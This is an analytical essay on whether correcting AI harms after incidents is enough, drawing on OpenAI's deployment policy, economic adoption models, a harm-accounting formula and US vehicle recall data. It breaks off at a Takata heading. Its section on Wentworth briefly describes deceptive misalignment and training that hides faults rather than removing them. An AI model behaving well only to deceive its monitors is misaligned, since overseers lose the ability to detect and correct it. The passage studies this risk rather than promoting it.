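# Whether fix-after-incident safety works for widely deployed AI models

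## The assumption and the steps a correction must complete

Fix-after-incident safety means relying on people to notice and correct the harms a product does in use, rather than preventing those harms before release. Makers of cars, medicines and software have long relied partly on this approach, alongside testing before sale. AI developers also test a model before release, expect the tests to miss some problems, and plan to fix those problems once they appear in use.

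Fix-after-incident safety assumes that after a few incidents, the people responsible recognise that the product causes the harm, they make a fix, and the harm stops. An incident here is an event in which a deployed system causes harm or nearly does. "A few" rules out cases where thousands of people come to harm before anybody sees a pattern. Stopping the harm also takes much more than designing a fix. A better airbag design, for example, protects nobody until the new airbags are in the cars. The assumption also takes for granted that the world can bear the harm done in the meantime, and most of the theoretical dispute is about this point.

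### Who relies on it

The clearest statement of this assumption from an AI developer is OpenAI's policy of "iterative deployment", or releasing systems in steps and learning from each one. The company's statement of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*, contrasts two views of AI progress. If very powerful AI arrives in one jump, developers should treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to call for, as OpenAI did when it at first withheld its early language model GPT-2. If progress is continuous, developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe. OpenAI now holds the continuous view and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

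OpenAI restated the policy in July 2026 in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. A small number of its staff had been using a new model built to work alone for long periods. They saw failures that the company's tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer also needs close monitoring and the ability to pause a model or roll it back to an earlier version. This episode is close to a best case for the assumption, because the model had few users and the company was watching closely and could cut off access by itself, so it is weak evidence about a model that millions of people outside the company already use.

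OpenAI combines later fixes with earlier safeguards. In the same statement of principles, it says that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers safeguards during research, internal use and public release, with incident response as a further layer. A month earlier, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asked governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before deployment. The company relies on correction for the harms that get past all of these measures. How much harm it leaves to correction is disputed. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the statement of principles tilts the company toward release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

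Some governments have taken a similar position on rules. In the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a committee appointed by India's IT ministry recommended a framework flexible enough to mitigate risks "as and when they emerge". It saw no need for a separate AI law at that stage and, other things being equal, ranked responsible innovation above "cautionary restraint". The committee wanted risk assessment to rest on empirical evidence of harm, and it wanted a national database of AI incidents, since a government that waits for harm needs some way to learn about it. But the policy of waiting came before the database, which the government's own summary, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), lists as a medium-term goal.

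India's position has since changed. S. Krishnan, the senior official who signed the foreword to the guidelines, said in July 2026 that the time had probably come to consider separate legislation, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). In October the government promised a consultation paper within a month, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026).

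In the United States, acting after harm has strong support from investors. *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025), from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that the law should punish people who do harm with AI and not regulate how models are built, much as no statute dictates how to build a computer. The firm's later *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* keeps that as its first item, though it also accepts some disclosure rules and government testing for national security risks. The Trump White House took a related position in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI and to stop states from regulating AI development, while leaving general laws on fraud and consumer protection in force.

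However, punishing a harm does not necessarily correct the model involved. A court can fine a fraudster and leave the model that wrote the fraudulent letters unchanged. Penalties lead to a correction only if they give someone who controls the model a reason to change it, and the administration's framework would bar states from penalising developers for what third parties unlawfully do with their models. Enforcement after harm, like a repair, also requires someone to notice the harm and establish its cause.

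### Five steps

A correction that works has to get through five steps:

1. Somebody notices the harm.
2. Somebody traces it to the model, rather than to the user, to another product or to bad luck.
3. The developer makes a fix.
4. The fix reaches every copy.
5. The fix holds, so that the same failure does not come back.

Five measures describe how well a correction goes. Suppose a company sells 10,000 electric kettles whose handles can work loose. The first owner is scalded on 1 March, but she and the next few owners to be scalded blame their own clumsiness. On 1 June an engineer comparing complaints realises that the handle is at fault. The *detection delay*, the time the responsible party takes after the first harm to notice the problem and trace it to its product, is therefore three months. A stronger handle is ready on 1 July, so the *remedy delay*, the time from recognition to an available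 fix, is one month. One owner fits the new handle on 15 July, so her kettle's *patch lag*, the time from the fix being available to its being installed on that copy, is two weeks. By 31 December, 6,000 owners have fitted the new handle, so the *completion rate*, the share of affected copies that have received the fix by a stated date, is 60%. *Recurrence* is the same kind of failure appearing again in copies that have received the fix, as would happen if some of the new handles also worked loose.

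The delays add up in a simple way. If there are $N$ affected copies, each doing harm at a steady rate $h$ per day, the total harm until every copy is fixed or out of use is roughly

$$H \approx hN(D + R + \bar{L})$$

where $D$ is the detection delay, $R$ the remedy delay and $\bar{L}$ the average patch lag. (For a copy that never gets the fix, count the lag until its owner throws it away. Recurrence adds a further term.) Suppose the 10,000 kettles together scald one person every ten days. About twelve people come to harm between 1 March and 1 July, before any fix exists. The 4,000 kettles still unrepaired at the end of the year go on scalding someone every 25 days for as long as people use them. The formula treats $N$ and $h$ as constant, which flatters a product whose use is growing quickly. A month of detection delay costs far more if the number of users doubles during it.

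### What a developer can change, and where the copies are

Most of the models in question are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model takes in text and calculates a response using numbers called weights, often many billions of them. The developer sets the weights by training, an automatic process that adjusts them little by little, over huge amounts of example text, until the output comes close to what the developer wants. Usually nobody can identify the weights behind a particular bad answer, so a developer can rarely repair a model the way a programmer repairs a faulty line of code.

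That leaves a few places to intervene. The quickest fix is to reword the system prompt, the instructions in ordinary language that the provider places before each conversation, usually out of the user's sight. This takes minutes. A filter is a separate program that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks what it classes as dangerous, without changing the model. In retraining, the developer changes the model's weights by training it further, on new examples or with new scoring of its answers. This is slower, and because every answer depends on the same weights, it can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. A modest amount of further training aimed at a particular task or habit is usually called fine-tuning.

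How many copies any of these fixes reaches depends on where the copies are. A hosted model runs on servers that its provider controls, and people reach it through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets other companies' software send requests to the model). One change on the servers reaches every user of that version, so patch lag is close to zero and completion is close to 100%. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer can publish a better version but cannot replace the copies on other people's machines. Models built into cars, phones, toys or medical devices fall in between. The manufacturer may be able to send an over-the-air update (a software change delivered remotely), but the device has to be switched on, connected and still supported. Otherwise the owner must bring it in, as with the kettle.

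### The corrections open to a developer who hosts a model

The idea of planning such fixes in advance, as a set of tools with a procedure for using them, goes back to *Deployment corrections*, a 2023 report by O'Brien, Ee and Williams from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They observed that work on catastrophic risk had concentrated on assessing models before release, and that very little public work covered what to do when a deployed model turned out to be dangerous. Their approach borrows from incident response in computer security and starts with restrictions ranging from blocking one user to destroying the model.

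| Kind of correction | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block particular people or groups, or keep access only for an approved list |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts, of calls to other software, of users, or of applications built on the model |
| Restrict capabilities or features | Filter outputs, shorten the text the model can take into account, stop users from fine-tuning it, limit how far it acts on its own, or try to train a dangerous ability out of it |
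| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, offer narrower versions, or cut the model off from web browsing and other tools |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model (and earlier versions if they may share the fault), cut the power, delete it, or bar its return until an independent review approves |

Developers can combine these. In one of the report's invented scenarios, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour, which suddenly makes autonomous agents built on its model practical. Journalists then discover that a political opposition has been using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, and lifts it again after spending several months tracking down the culprits. Because journalists detect the misuse in this scenario, the report lists public journalism among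 the sources a developer's security team should watch.

O'Brien and colleagues place these tools within a four-part process: preparation, monitoring, execution, and recovery with follow-up. Preparation means deciding beforehand what would trigger a restriction, who may order it, and what customers will fall back on if the service disappears. Fallbacks matter because withdrawing a model, the harshest tool, becomes more disruptive as the model spreads. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, when hardly anything depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate once hospitals or power companies have built on a model, and that a company that does withdraw its model may lose customers to a less careful rival. So a company that can shut off every copy of a model at once may still be unwilling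 to do it.

Some tools are also more likely than others to produce a lasting fix. Training on human feedback, the researchers note, steers a model away from dangerous outputs but does not directly remove the dangerous capability. The capability may therefore remain in the weights, and a differently worded request could bring it out again.

The framework covers only hosted models. It explicitly excludes open-weight releases, naming BLOOM and Llama-2, because the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" once other people hold the weights. Its first recommendation to developers is to keep control over access. Under the framework, good engineering starts by designing hazards out before release, and corrections are for cases where that falls short. A follow-up from the same group, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), treats corrections as one layer among several,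 because even strong assessments may miss risks and later improvements or new uses can add more.

### What would count as evidence

Records support the assumption for a given kind of product when they show that the responsible party identified the cause after a handful of incidents, that the fix reached nearly all copies while most were still in use, and that people who looked for the failure again did not find it. Evidence against it includes long detection delays, completion rates that level off well below 100%, and failures that return in corrected copies.

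The strength of the case against relying on later fixes depends on which step fails. If the main difficulty in other industries turns out to be getting the fix to every copy, then hosted models largely avoid it, and the case applies mainly to open weights and models on devices. If harms go unnoticed for years, or nobody traces them to their cause, a provider's control over its servers does not help, because the provider does not know there is anything to correct. Control also does not help when fixes fail to hold, because a hosted model can receive a bad fix everywhere at once.

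Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. An announcement that a developer has fixed a problem covers only the third step. A lack of reported incidents is equally consistent with a safe product and one that nobody is monitoring. Detection delays can be measured only for harms that someone eventually detected, so averages from incident records are probably too short.

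## Theory: when learning from harm is enough

The classic defence of learning from harm is *Searching for Safety* (1988), by the Berkeley political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. It contrasts two ways of dealing with danger. Under *anticipation*, a central authority predicts dangers and tries to prevent them, as when a regulator bans a drug. Under *resilience*, people cope with dangers after they appear and learn from them, as when drug companies develop treatments for a new disease. Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy, but accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

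Wildavsky's case rests on how little anyone can predict. In his view, money spent guarding against a danger that never arrives is lost, whereas wealth, knowledge and spare capacity help against dangers that nobody foresaw. People also learn from errors, so a society that allows fewer trials corrects fewer of its existing errors. And suppressing a risk in one place often moves it to people with less practice in handling it. He called the opposing ideal "trial without error". In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter written days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he denied that the accident had refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All".

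*The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) had already described an exception to Wildavsky's argument. Where the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. So someone can accept the argument and still want AI developers to prevent certain harms before release. The dispute is then about which harms fall under the exception.

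### Resilience applied to AI

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the argument to AI. They expect AI to spread through society much as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and doubt that a "superintelligence" beyond human control is coming. They argue that rules based on predicted risks suit AI badly because its risks are hard to ascertain before deployment. They think liability (making whoever causes a harm pay for it) works better, though causation is often uncertain and the threat of lawsuits can discourage development. They prefer resilience, meaning acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does.

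Resilience in their sense demands more than fix-after-incident safety, so a developer that releases a model and waits for complaints is not practising it. Their list of measures includes early warning systems, compulsory reporting of adverse events, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences against attack, all of which somebody has to build in advance.

In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the pair point to computer worms, programs that spread by themselves between computers. Defenders contained them with rewards for reporting flaws, better operating systems, automated testing and better patching, without restricting access to computers. The pair concede that attackers had the advantage for a while, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They also concede that governments have invested little in resilience, because that requires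 many agencies to work together, while the executive can restrict a few AI companies by itself. The reliance on defences that largely do not exist yet seems to me the weakest part of the practical case.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that minor failures come before serious ones, because organisations give a system consequential decisions only after it has done well at smaller ones. If a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. The OpenAI model that misbehaved while only a few staff were using it fits this pattern.

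The argument covers faults that appear while the stakes are low. It does not cover a system that behaves well in tests but badly once it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem in which defenders have an advantage because they can examine the model's internals. A 2026 critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, adds that gradual early effects do not prove that later effects will also be gradual.

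### Collingridge's dilemma

Correcting a technology after its harms appear works only if people can still change it by then. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge questioned whether they can. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. Once they know, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge thought it hopeless to try to forecast better, so he wanted societies to choose technologies whose mistakes people can detect quickly and correct cheaply.

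By that standard a hosted model looks good, because its provider can alter it in minutes. But the dependence he described can build up around a hosted model too. O'Brien and colleagues worried that hospitals and power companies might come to rely on one. Whole designs can also become entrenched. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans gives the example of nuclear power, where military criteria drove the early choice of reactor designs over others that might have been safer and more efficient. If a serious harm turns out to be inherent in today's way of building AI, the alternatives may by then be too far behind to replace it. Gans therefore suggests that governments fund rival designs even while one dominates the market.

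Regulators also face a version of the dilemma. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that the capacity to govern very powerful AI will take years to build, so governments need to start before such systems exist. That advice holds even for someone who wants to delay restrictions until the harms are clearer.

### Wentworth's broken loop

The most direct criticism of trial and error in AI comes from John Wentworth, a researcher in alignment, the problem of getting an AI to do what people actually want. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) grants that in most technical fields people try a design, see what goes wrong and repeat until it works. Wentworth argues that if this loop works for AI, humanity probably survives anyway, so anyone who wants to reduce the risk of extinction should concentrate on the cases where it fails. This argument is about where to direct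 effort. By itself it gives no reason to think those cases are likely, so he also needs his account of how the loop fails.

Two of the ways learning from harm can fail were already familiar. In a *fast takeoff*, AI abilities jump so suddenly that the first system past the jump has to be right on the first try. In *deceptive misalignment*, a model behaves well to deceive the people watching it, so they see nothing wrong.

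Wentworth spends more time on problems that people hide from themselves. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop writing error messages, the software fails silently, and customers are no better off. He thinks training on human feedback has the same flaw. Human raters score a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards whatever scores well. This removes some real faults, but it also removes the visible signs of faults that raters tend to overlook. Unlike a sudden takeoff, this could happen with weak models.

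People may also not know what to look for. In one of his examples, somebody asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator and publishes the working design, but never thinks to ask whether it can easily be turned into a bomb. Another is leaded petrol, whose effects a laboratory test would have missed unless it ran for decades on a large scale. But physicians were already warning about lead in petrol in the 1920s, so it is at least as good an example of a harm that some people suspected and nobody with authority stopped.

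His last reason, taken from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that trial and error does not work for goals that nobody can measure. People can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help him decide whether he should, because no quick measurement distinguishes good help from successful persuasion.

#### What earlier tries can teach

Some researchers accept that the critical case allows only one try but think developers can still learn before it arrives. Developers can build small models with deliberate faults, test whether their methods find the faults, and study real failures in weaker systems. Engineers learn from scale models and smaller bridges in the same way, even though a bridge has to stand the first time traffic crosses it. But nothing in AI forces a developer to finish learning before going ahead, or makes clear which small experiments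 resemble the real case, so the problem is more institutional than scientific.

A reply from October 2025, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, applies Wentworth's list to a hypothetical AI about as capable as a thousand very clever people. The AI is trained to accept correction and shutdown, reasons in readable text, and is constantly watched by specialists. The author asks whether its makers could improve it step by step until it accepted correction reliably. The author groups the dangers into three and guesses the chance that each proves fatal: 25% for a sudden jump in ability, 50% for deception and hidden problems, and 70% for confusion about the goal. If they are independent, the chance of escaping all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. Like Wentworth, the author expects the attempt to fail, but denies that anyone can know it will.

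In an answer posted beneath that reply, a commenter who appears to be Wentworth argues that training can reward a model for seeming to search its own reasoning for faults, but cannot directly reward the search itself. The commenter adds that people who measure an easy stand-in for something hard usually end up measuring something else. Fields that make progress anyway do so partly because enough customers can recognise a bad product. Whether users can recognise a bad product is therefore a useful test of when the loop works. Someone scalded by a faulty kettle knows it, but someone who gets subtly bad advice from a chatbot may never find out.

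Whether fixing problems after incidents works also depends on how many rounds of noticing and fixing fit before the critical case arrives. A year has room for about 90 rounds if each takes four days, but only one if noticing alone takes 300 days. A fast takeoff leaves too few rounds, and more time would help with that. More time would do much less about deception and hidden problems, because with these a developer can go through many rounds and learn little.

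### When liability is enough

Noticing a harm does not give anyone a reason to fix it. Liability can supply the reason without a regulator having to write safety rules in advance. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which a law journal published in 1984, identified four considerations that decide between the two:

- **Knowledge.** If a company understands its risks better than a regulator does, liability has the advantage, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the company.
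- **Ability to pay.** Liability deters poorly when the harm could exceed everything the company owns.
- **Chance of a lawsuit.** It also deters poorly when victims are unlikely to sue, for instance because the harm is thinly spread, slow to appear or hard to trace.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts mostly cost money when harm has occurred, while a regulator costs money all the time.

A companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), found that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best. This is because regulators lack information, and companies give less weight to liability they may never have to pay.

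*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines inability to pay in more detail. Suppose a company with $100 million in assets has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the company can lose at most what it owns, so its expected liability is only $1 million. It would turn down a $5 million precaution that removed the risk, even though the precaution would prevent expected harm of twenty times its cost.

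For AI, some of these considerations favour liability and others count against it. Developers know their models better than any regulator does, which favours liability. But scattered users who cannot trace a harm to a model are unlikely to sue. And if a catastrophe caused more damage than any company could pay for, liability would give developers far too little incentive to prevent it and would not fully compensate the victims.

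### How fast to adopt something that might be dangerous

Economists have asked how quickly a society should adopt a technology before it knows the harms. Their answers depend on how the society learns about those harms and whether adoption can be reversed.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. With probability $\mu$ a disaster is coming, meaning that the new technology will prove to have many harmful uses. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate $\lambda$ per year. Each sector using the new technology when disaster strikes has a probability $\eta$ of being unable to switch back. People learn only from the passage of time, and each year without disaster makes them more confident:

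$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = -\lambda\mu(1-\mu)$$

A sector should switch once its extra output today exceeds the expected loss from being stuck:

$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}-\frac{(\alpha-\delta)Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

Here $Q_N$ and $Q_O$ are the qualities of the new and old technologies, and $g_N$ and $g_O$ are their growth rates. The parameter $\alpha$ measures how well the new technology suits the sector, $\delta$ is the damage it does after a disaster, and $\rho$ is the rate at which people discount the future. The bracket is the value, over all later years, of the old technology's output minus what the new one yields net of its damage.

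Adoption therefore starts slowly and speeds up later. In the paper's example, $\mu$ starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to abandon it. After 20 years without a disaster, $\mu$ has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. Faster growth justifies a longer delay here because the potential damage grows along with the technology, while a short wait sacrifices little compared with the later gains. Companies that bear only part of the damage will adopt too fast.

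The forty-year figure should not be taken as a forecast. The parameters are very uncertain, as Acemoglu and Lensman say, and the figure depends heavily on the assumption that people learn at the same rate however little they use the technology.

Gans changes that assumption. In this model there are two periods, and society learns about harm by using the technology. Each unit of use brings a benefit $b$ and, if the technology is harmful, damage $d$, which is larger than $b$. The more of it people use in the first period, the likelier they are to discover the harm, and full use reveals it for certain. If society can then stop, full adoption at the start is worth

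$$b - \mu d + \beta(1-\mu)b$$

where $\beta$ is the weight placed on the second period. Take $b = 1$, $d = 4$ and $\beta = 0.9$. Without learning, adoption pays only if the chance of harm is below 25%. With learning it pays up to about 39%, because a first-period loss buys the knowledge of whether to continue. (The January 2024 draft prints a formula that gives a higher threshold, owing to what looks like a sign error. The figure here follows from the payoff above.)

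If society cannot stop, the same numbers give different advice. At a 20% chance of harm, the best course is to adopt about 69% in the first period, where a reversible technology would justify 100%. At 27%, where nobody would adopt without learning, it is worth adopting about 45% to find out more. Gans compares each case with a world in which nobody learns anything:

| Source of learning | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
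|---|---|---|
| Use | Adopt faster | Slower if the technology looked worthwhile at the outset, possibly faster if it did not |
| Time and laboratory work | No change | Slower if it looked worthwhile, no change if it did not |

For a hosted model, the top left cell gives a reasonable theoretical case for releasing early and correcting later. But it assumes that harm is detected promptly. With the numbers above and a 30% chance of harm, early adoption stops being worthwhile if full use of a harmful technology has less than about a 47% chance of revealing the harm. People who use a harmful product for a whole period without noticing the harm still suffer it, and they end up more confident in the product than they should be.

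Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow both kinds of learning at once, including learning about side effects that appear only after a technology has been in wide use for some time. They assume that society cannot scale the technology back down, and that the company undervalues the harm or overvalues the gains. Under these assumptions, the policy that does best in the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may scale in each period, which the regulator resets as evidence arrives. Among the policies that do equally well in the worst case, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. For a developer releasing models in steps, the wait between steps therefore matters as much as their size.

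In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) reach a compatible scheme through a different argument. In their model, taxes on expected harm work poorly because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe each developer's beliefs. The paper proposes that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a limited trial. If there is a trial, the regulator uses its results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it.

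### A formula for the harm that gets through

The simple formula given earlier needs two additions to compare kinds of correction. Let $c(t)$ be the completion rate $t$ days after the fix comes out, and let $e$ be the fix's effectiveness, the share of the harm it prevents in a copy that has it. With the other symbols as in the simple formula, the total harm up to $T$ days after the fix comes out is

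$$H = hN\left[D + R + \int_0^T \bigl(1 - e\,c(t)\bigr)\,dt\right]$$

Suppose a hosted model causes 100 harms a day. The provider notices after three days and releases a fix one day later that reaches every user at once. If the fix is perfect, the total is 400 harms. If it prevents 80% of the harm, 20 harms a day continue, and the total reaches 7,700 after another year.

Suppose a physical product causes the same daily harm. The maker needs 300 days to recognise the problem and 60 to design a repair. Owners then bring the product in at a steady pace until, after a year, 70% have had the repair. These figures are invented, but they are meant to resemble a slow recall. Even though the repair works perfectly, the total harm comes to almost 60,000.

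| Case | Detection delay | Remedy delay | Completion rate | Effectiveness | Harms before the fix | Harms in the following year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, perfect fix | 3 days | 1 day | 100% at once | 100% | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Hosted model, partial fix | 3 days | 1 day | 100% at once | 80% | 400 | 7,300 | 7,700 |
| Hosted model, slow detection | 300 days | 1 day | 100% at once | 100% | 30,100 | 0 | 30,100 |
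| Recall-like product | 300 days | 60 days | Rises to 70% over the year | 100% | 36,000 | 23,725 | 59,725 |

Control over every copy removes only part of the total harm. The hosted model with slow detection causes about half as much harm as the recalled product, even though its fix is instant and perfect. With these numbers, raising a fix's effectiveness from 80% to 90% prevents 3,650 harms over the year, as many as noticing the problem 36 days sooner. The provider in the first two rows could shorten its detection delay by at most three days.

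The 7,700 figure assumes that nobody acts on the remaining 20 harms a day. If the provider keeps noticing and fixing problems in four-day rounds, each removing 80% of the remaining harm, the total over all rounds is only 500. Even if the provider needs 300 incidents to notice a problem each time, so that later rounds are slower, the total after a year is about 1,240. An imperfect fix is therefore tolerable as long as somebody keeps looking for the remaining harm. It leads to much more harm when the provider announces success and stops looking, or when the fix removes the signs of harm more thoroughly than the harm itself, as Wentworth fears training on human feedback will do.

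### What the formula leaves out

The number of copies is still constant in this version. If use of the model doubles every 100 days instead, the number of harms before the fix barely rises with the quick correction, from 400 to about 406, but goes from 30,100 to about 102,000 with the slow one.

The formula also assumes that a fix stays equally effective over time. That is more realistic for a loose kettle handle than for a model that people are trying to misuse, because they look for ways around the fix and share what works. If a fix starts out perfect and steadily loses half its effect over a year, about 9,100 harms get through in that year, more than with a fix that stays 80% effective. Monitoring and repeated fixes can reduce that number, but the developer may have to keep doing this work indefinitely.

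The formula's most serious omission is a first incident too large to recover from. It adds up harms as if the world could still respond after each one. If the first harm kills a large share of the population, or permanently puts control of a country in the wrong hands, there is no later chance to apply the lesson. Short delays and perfect completion don't help in this case, because they only reduce harm after the first incident.

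Learning could still help if near misses or smaller failures of the same kind came first. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that they usually will, because organisations test systems on small tasks before trusting them with large ones. But if the loop breaks for the reasons Wentworth gives, the small failures might never happen or might go unnoticed. The answer probably differs between hazards. A model that gives bad medical advice will do so many times on a small scale before it does so on a large one. A model that helps someone make a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic might give no comparable warning. For a hazard like that, even Wildavsky and Weiner's rule calls for prevention.

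## Recall records: how many faulty vehicles get repaired

American car recalls are a good test of the fourth step, getting the fix to every copy, because manufacturers have to count the vehicles they repair. They report the counts to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees recalls.

### How a recall works

A recall begins when the manufacturer or NHTSA decides that a vehicle has a safety defect or does not meet a federal safety standard. The manufacturer must tell NHTSA about a defect within five working days, according to *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a study by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. The manufacturer then has 60 days to write to registered owners by first-class mail. If no repair exists yet, this letter can only warn them, and a second letter follows once dealers can do the repair.

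The repair is free, but federal law does not require the owner to get it. Dealers may not sell new cars with outstanding recalls, and rental companies may not rent out recalled cars until they are repaired, but used-car dealers may sell them unrepaired. The manufacturer reports its repairs to NHTSA every quarter for two years, then once a year for three more.

From these reports NHTSA works out the completion rate:

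$$\text{completion rate} = \frac{\text{vehicles repaired}}{\text{vehicles recalled} - \text{vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable}}$$

The completion rate counts vehicles that a dealer inspects and finds sound as repaired, and it excludes vehicles that are unavailable for repair. If a manufacturer recalls 1,000 cars, of which owners have scrapped 100 and dealers have repaired 540, the rate is 60% rather than 54%. Excluding scrapped cars is reasonable because they no longer pose a risk. But NHTSA cannot verify the manufacturers' figures, and some cars recorded as unavailable are still on the road, which makes the rate higher than it should be. In NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), one industry source estimates that records wrongly class up to half of vehicles in transit as unreachable.

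### What NHTSA found

NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), the largest recent analysis, covers 3,297 recalls of cars and other light vehicles from 2010 to 2022. These recalls involved about 336 million vehicles, counting a vehicle once for each time it was recalled. By the fifth quarterly report, about 15 months after the repair became available, the major manufacturers had repaired 61% of the vehicles. The yearly rate ranged from 52% in 2015 to 69% in 2022. That left more than 100 million repairs undone. In the previous section's invented recall, 70% of products were repaired after a year, which is somewhat better than these results.

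The best predictors of the completion rate were the age of the oldest vehicle in the recall, the manufacturer, and the time between the manufacturer's report to NHTSA and the notice to owners that a repair was available. This interval is close to the remedy delay in the earlier formula. Even with all three predictors, NHTSA's statistical model came within ten percentage points of the true rate for only 61% of recalls. NHTSA has no data on some other factors that may matter, such as owners' incomes and how dangerous they thought the defect was.

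NHTSA published the study in two editions that give different figures for the effects of age and delay. NHTSA's later reports link to the numbered edition. The other edition, *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), is on the agency's website.

| Group of recalls | Numbered edition | Website edition |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest vehicle 0–3 years old | 84% | 84% |
| Oldest vehicle 4–9 years old | 63% | 34% |
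| Oldest vehicle 10 or more years old | 34% | 63% |
| Repair available within 60 days | about 67% | about 80% |
| Repair available only after a year | about 45% | about 50% |

The numbered edition is almost certainly right about age. The website edition's table swaps the two older rows, which contradicts both its own text, where completion falls with age, and its own appendix. For 2018 recalls in which the oldest vehicle dated from 2009 to 2014, the appendix gives completion rates between 56% and 73%, so the average for that group cannot be the 40% shown in the table.

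The disagreement about delay is harder to settle, but the lower pair of figures fits the overall rate better. In recalls from 2021 to 2025, about 53% of vehicles had a repair available within two months, according to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026). If owners had 80% of those vehicles repaired and at least 50% of the rest, the total would be at least 66%, well above the overall rate of 61%. The periods differ, so this is only a rough check. In both editions, completion is more than 20 points lower when the repair takes a year to become available.

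Delay probably does not cause all of that drop, because some of the slowest recalls also involved very old cars. But NHTSA thinks owners who ask for a repair and learn that there are no parts may lose interest. If so, a slow remedy does harm both during the delay, when nobody can get the repair, and afterwards, when fewer people get it. The formula in the previous section treated the remedy delay and the completion rate as independent, which is too optimistic for recalls.

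#### The latest figures

In 2025 manufacturers issued 891 vehicle recalls covering 29.3 million vehicles. The average completion rate for recalls from 2024 was 73.4%, the highest in the 11 years that NHTSA shows. This series includes buses and heavy trucks, so it is not comparable with the 61%. The 2024 figure is also likely to fall, because it leaves out many of the recalls with slow remedies. It counts only recalls that had reached their fifth quarterly report, or 100% completion, in time for publication in March 2026. The rate has not improved steadily across the series. It was 73.0% for recalls from 2018, 61.5% for 2021 and 67.0% for 2023.

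Repairs take longest to become available in large recalls. Between 2021 and 2025, a repair was available within two months in 79% of recalls, but those recalls covered only 53% of recalled vehicles. For another 21% of vehicles, a repair took more than six months to become available.

### Why owners do not come in

The 2026 study of recall notices suggests some reasons why vehicles go unrepaired. One manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with outstanding recalls might not be getting its letters. In older recalls, up to 30% of unrepaired vehicles change owner or address each year. Some owners who get the letter mistake it for a sales trick or a scam, and others misunderstand it. In focus groups about the Takata airbags, which can explode and throw metal at the driver, many people thought the airbag might merely fail to inflate. In a 2018 survey, 40% of owners gave inconvenience as their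 main reason for not getting the repair.

Recalled cars are less likely to be repaired as they age. The first owner goes back to the dealer for servicing under warranty, and the dealer has a current address and a reason to keep the customer happy. Ten years later, the car may be on its third owner, who uses a local garage. A survey of 715 such garages found that many do not actively check for recalls.

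### Takata

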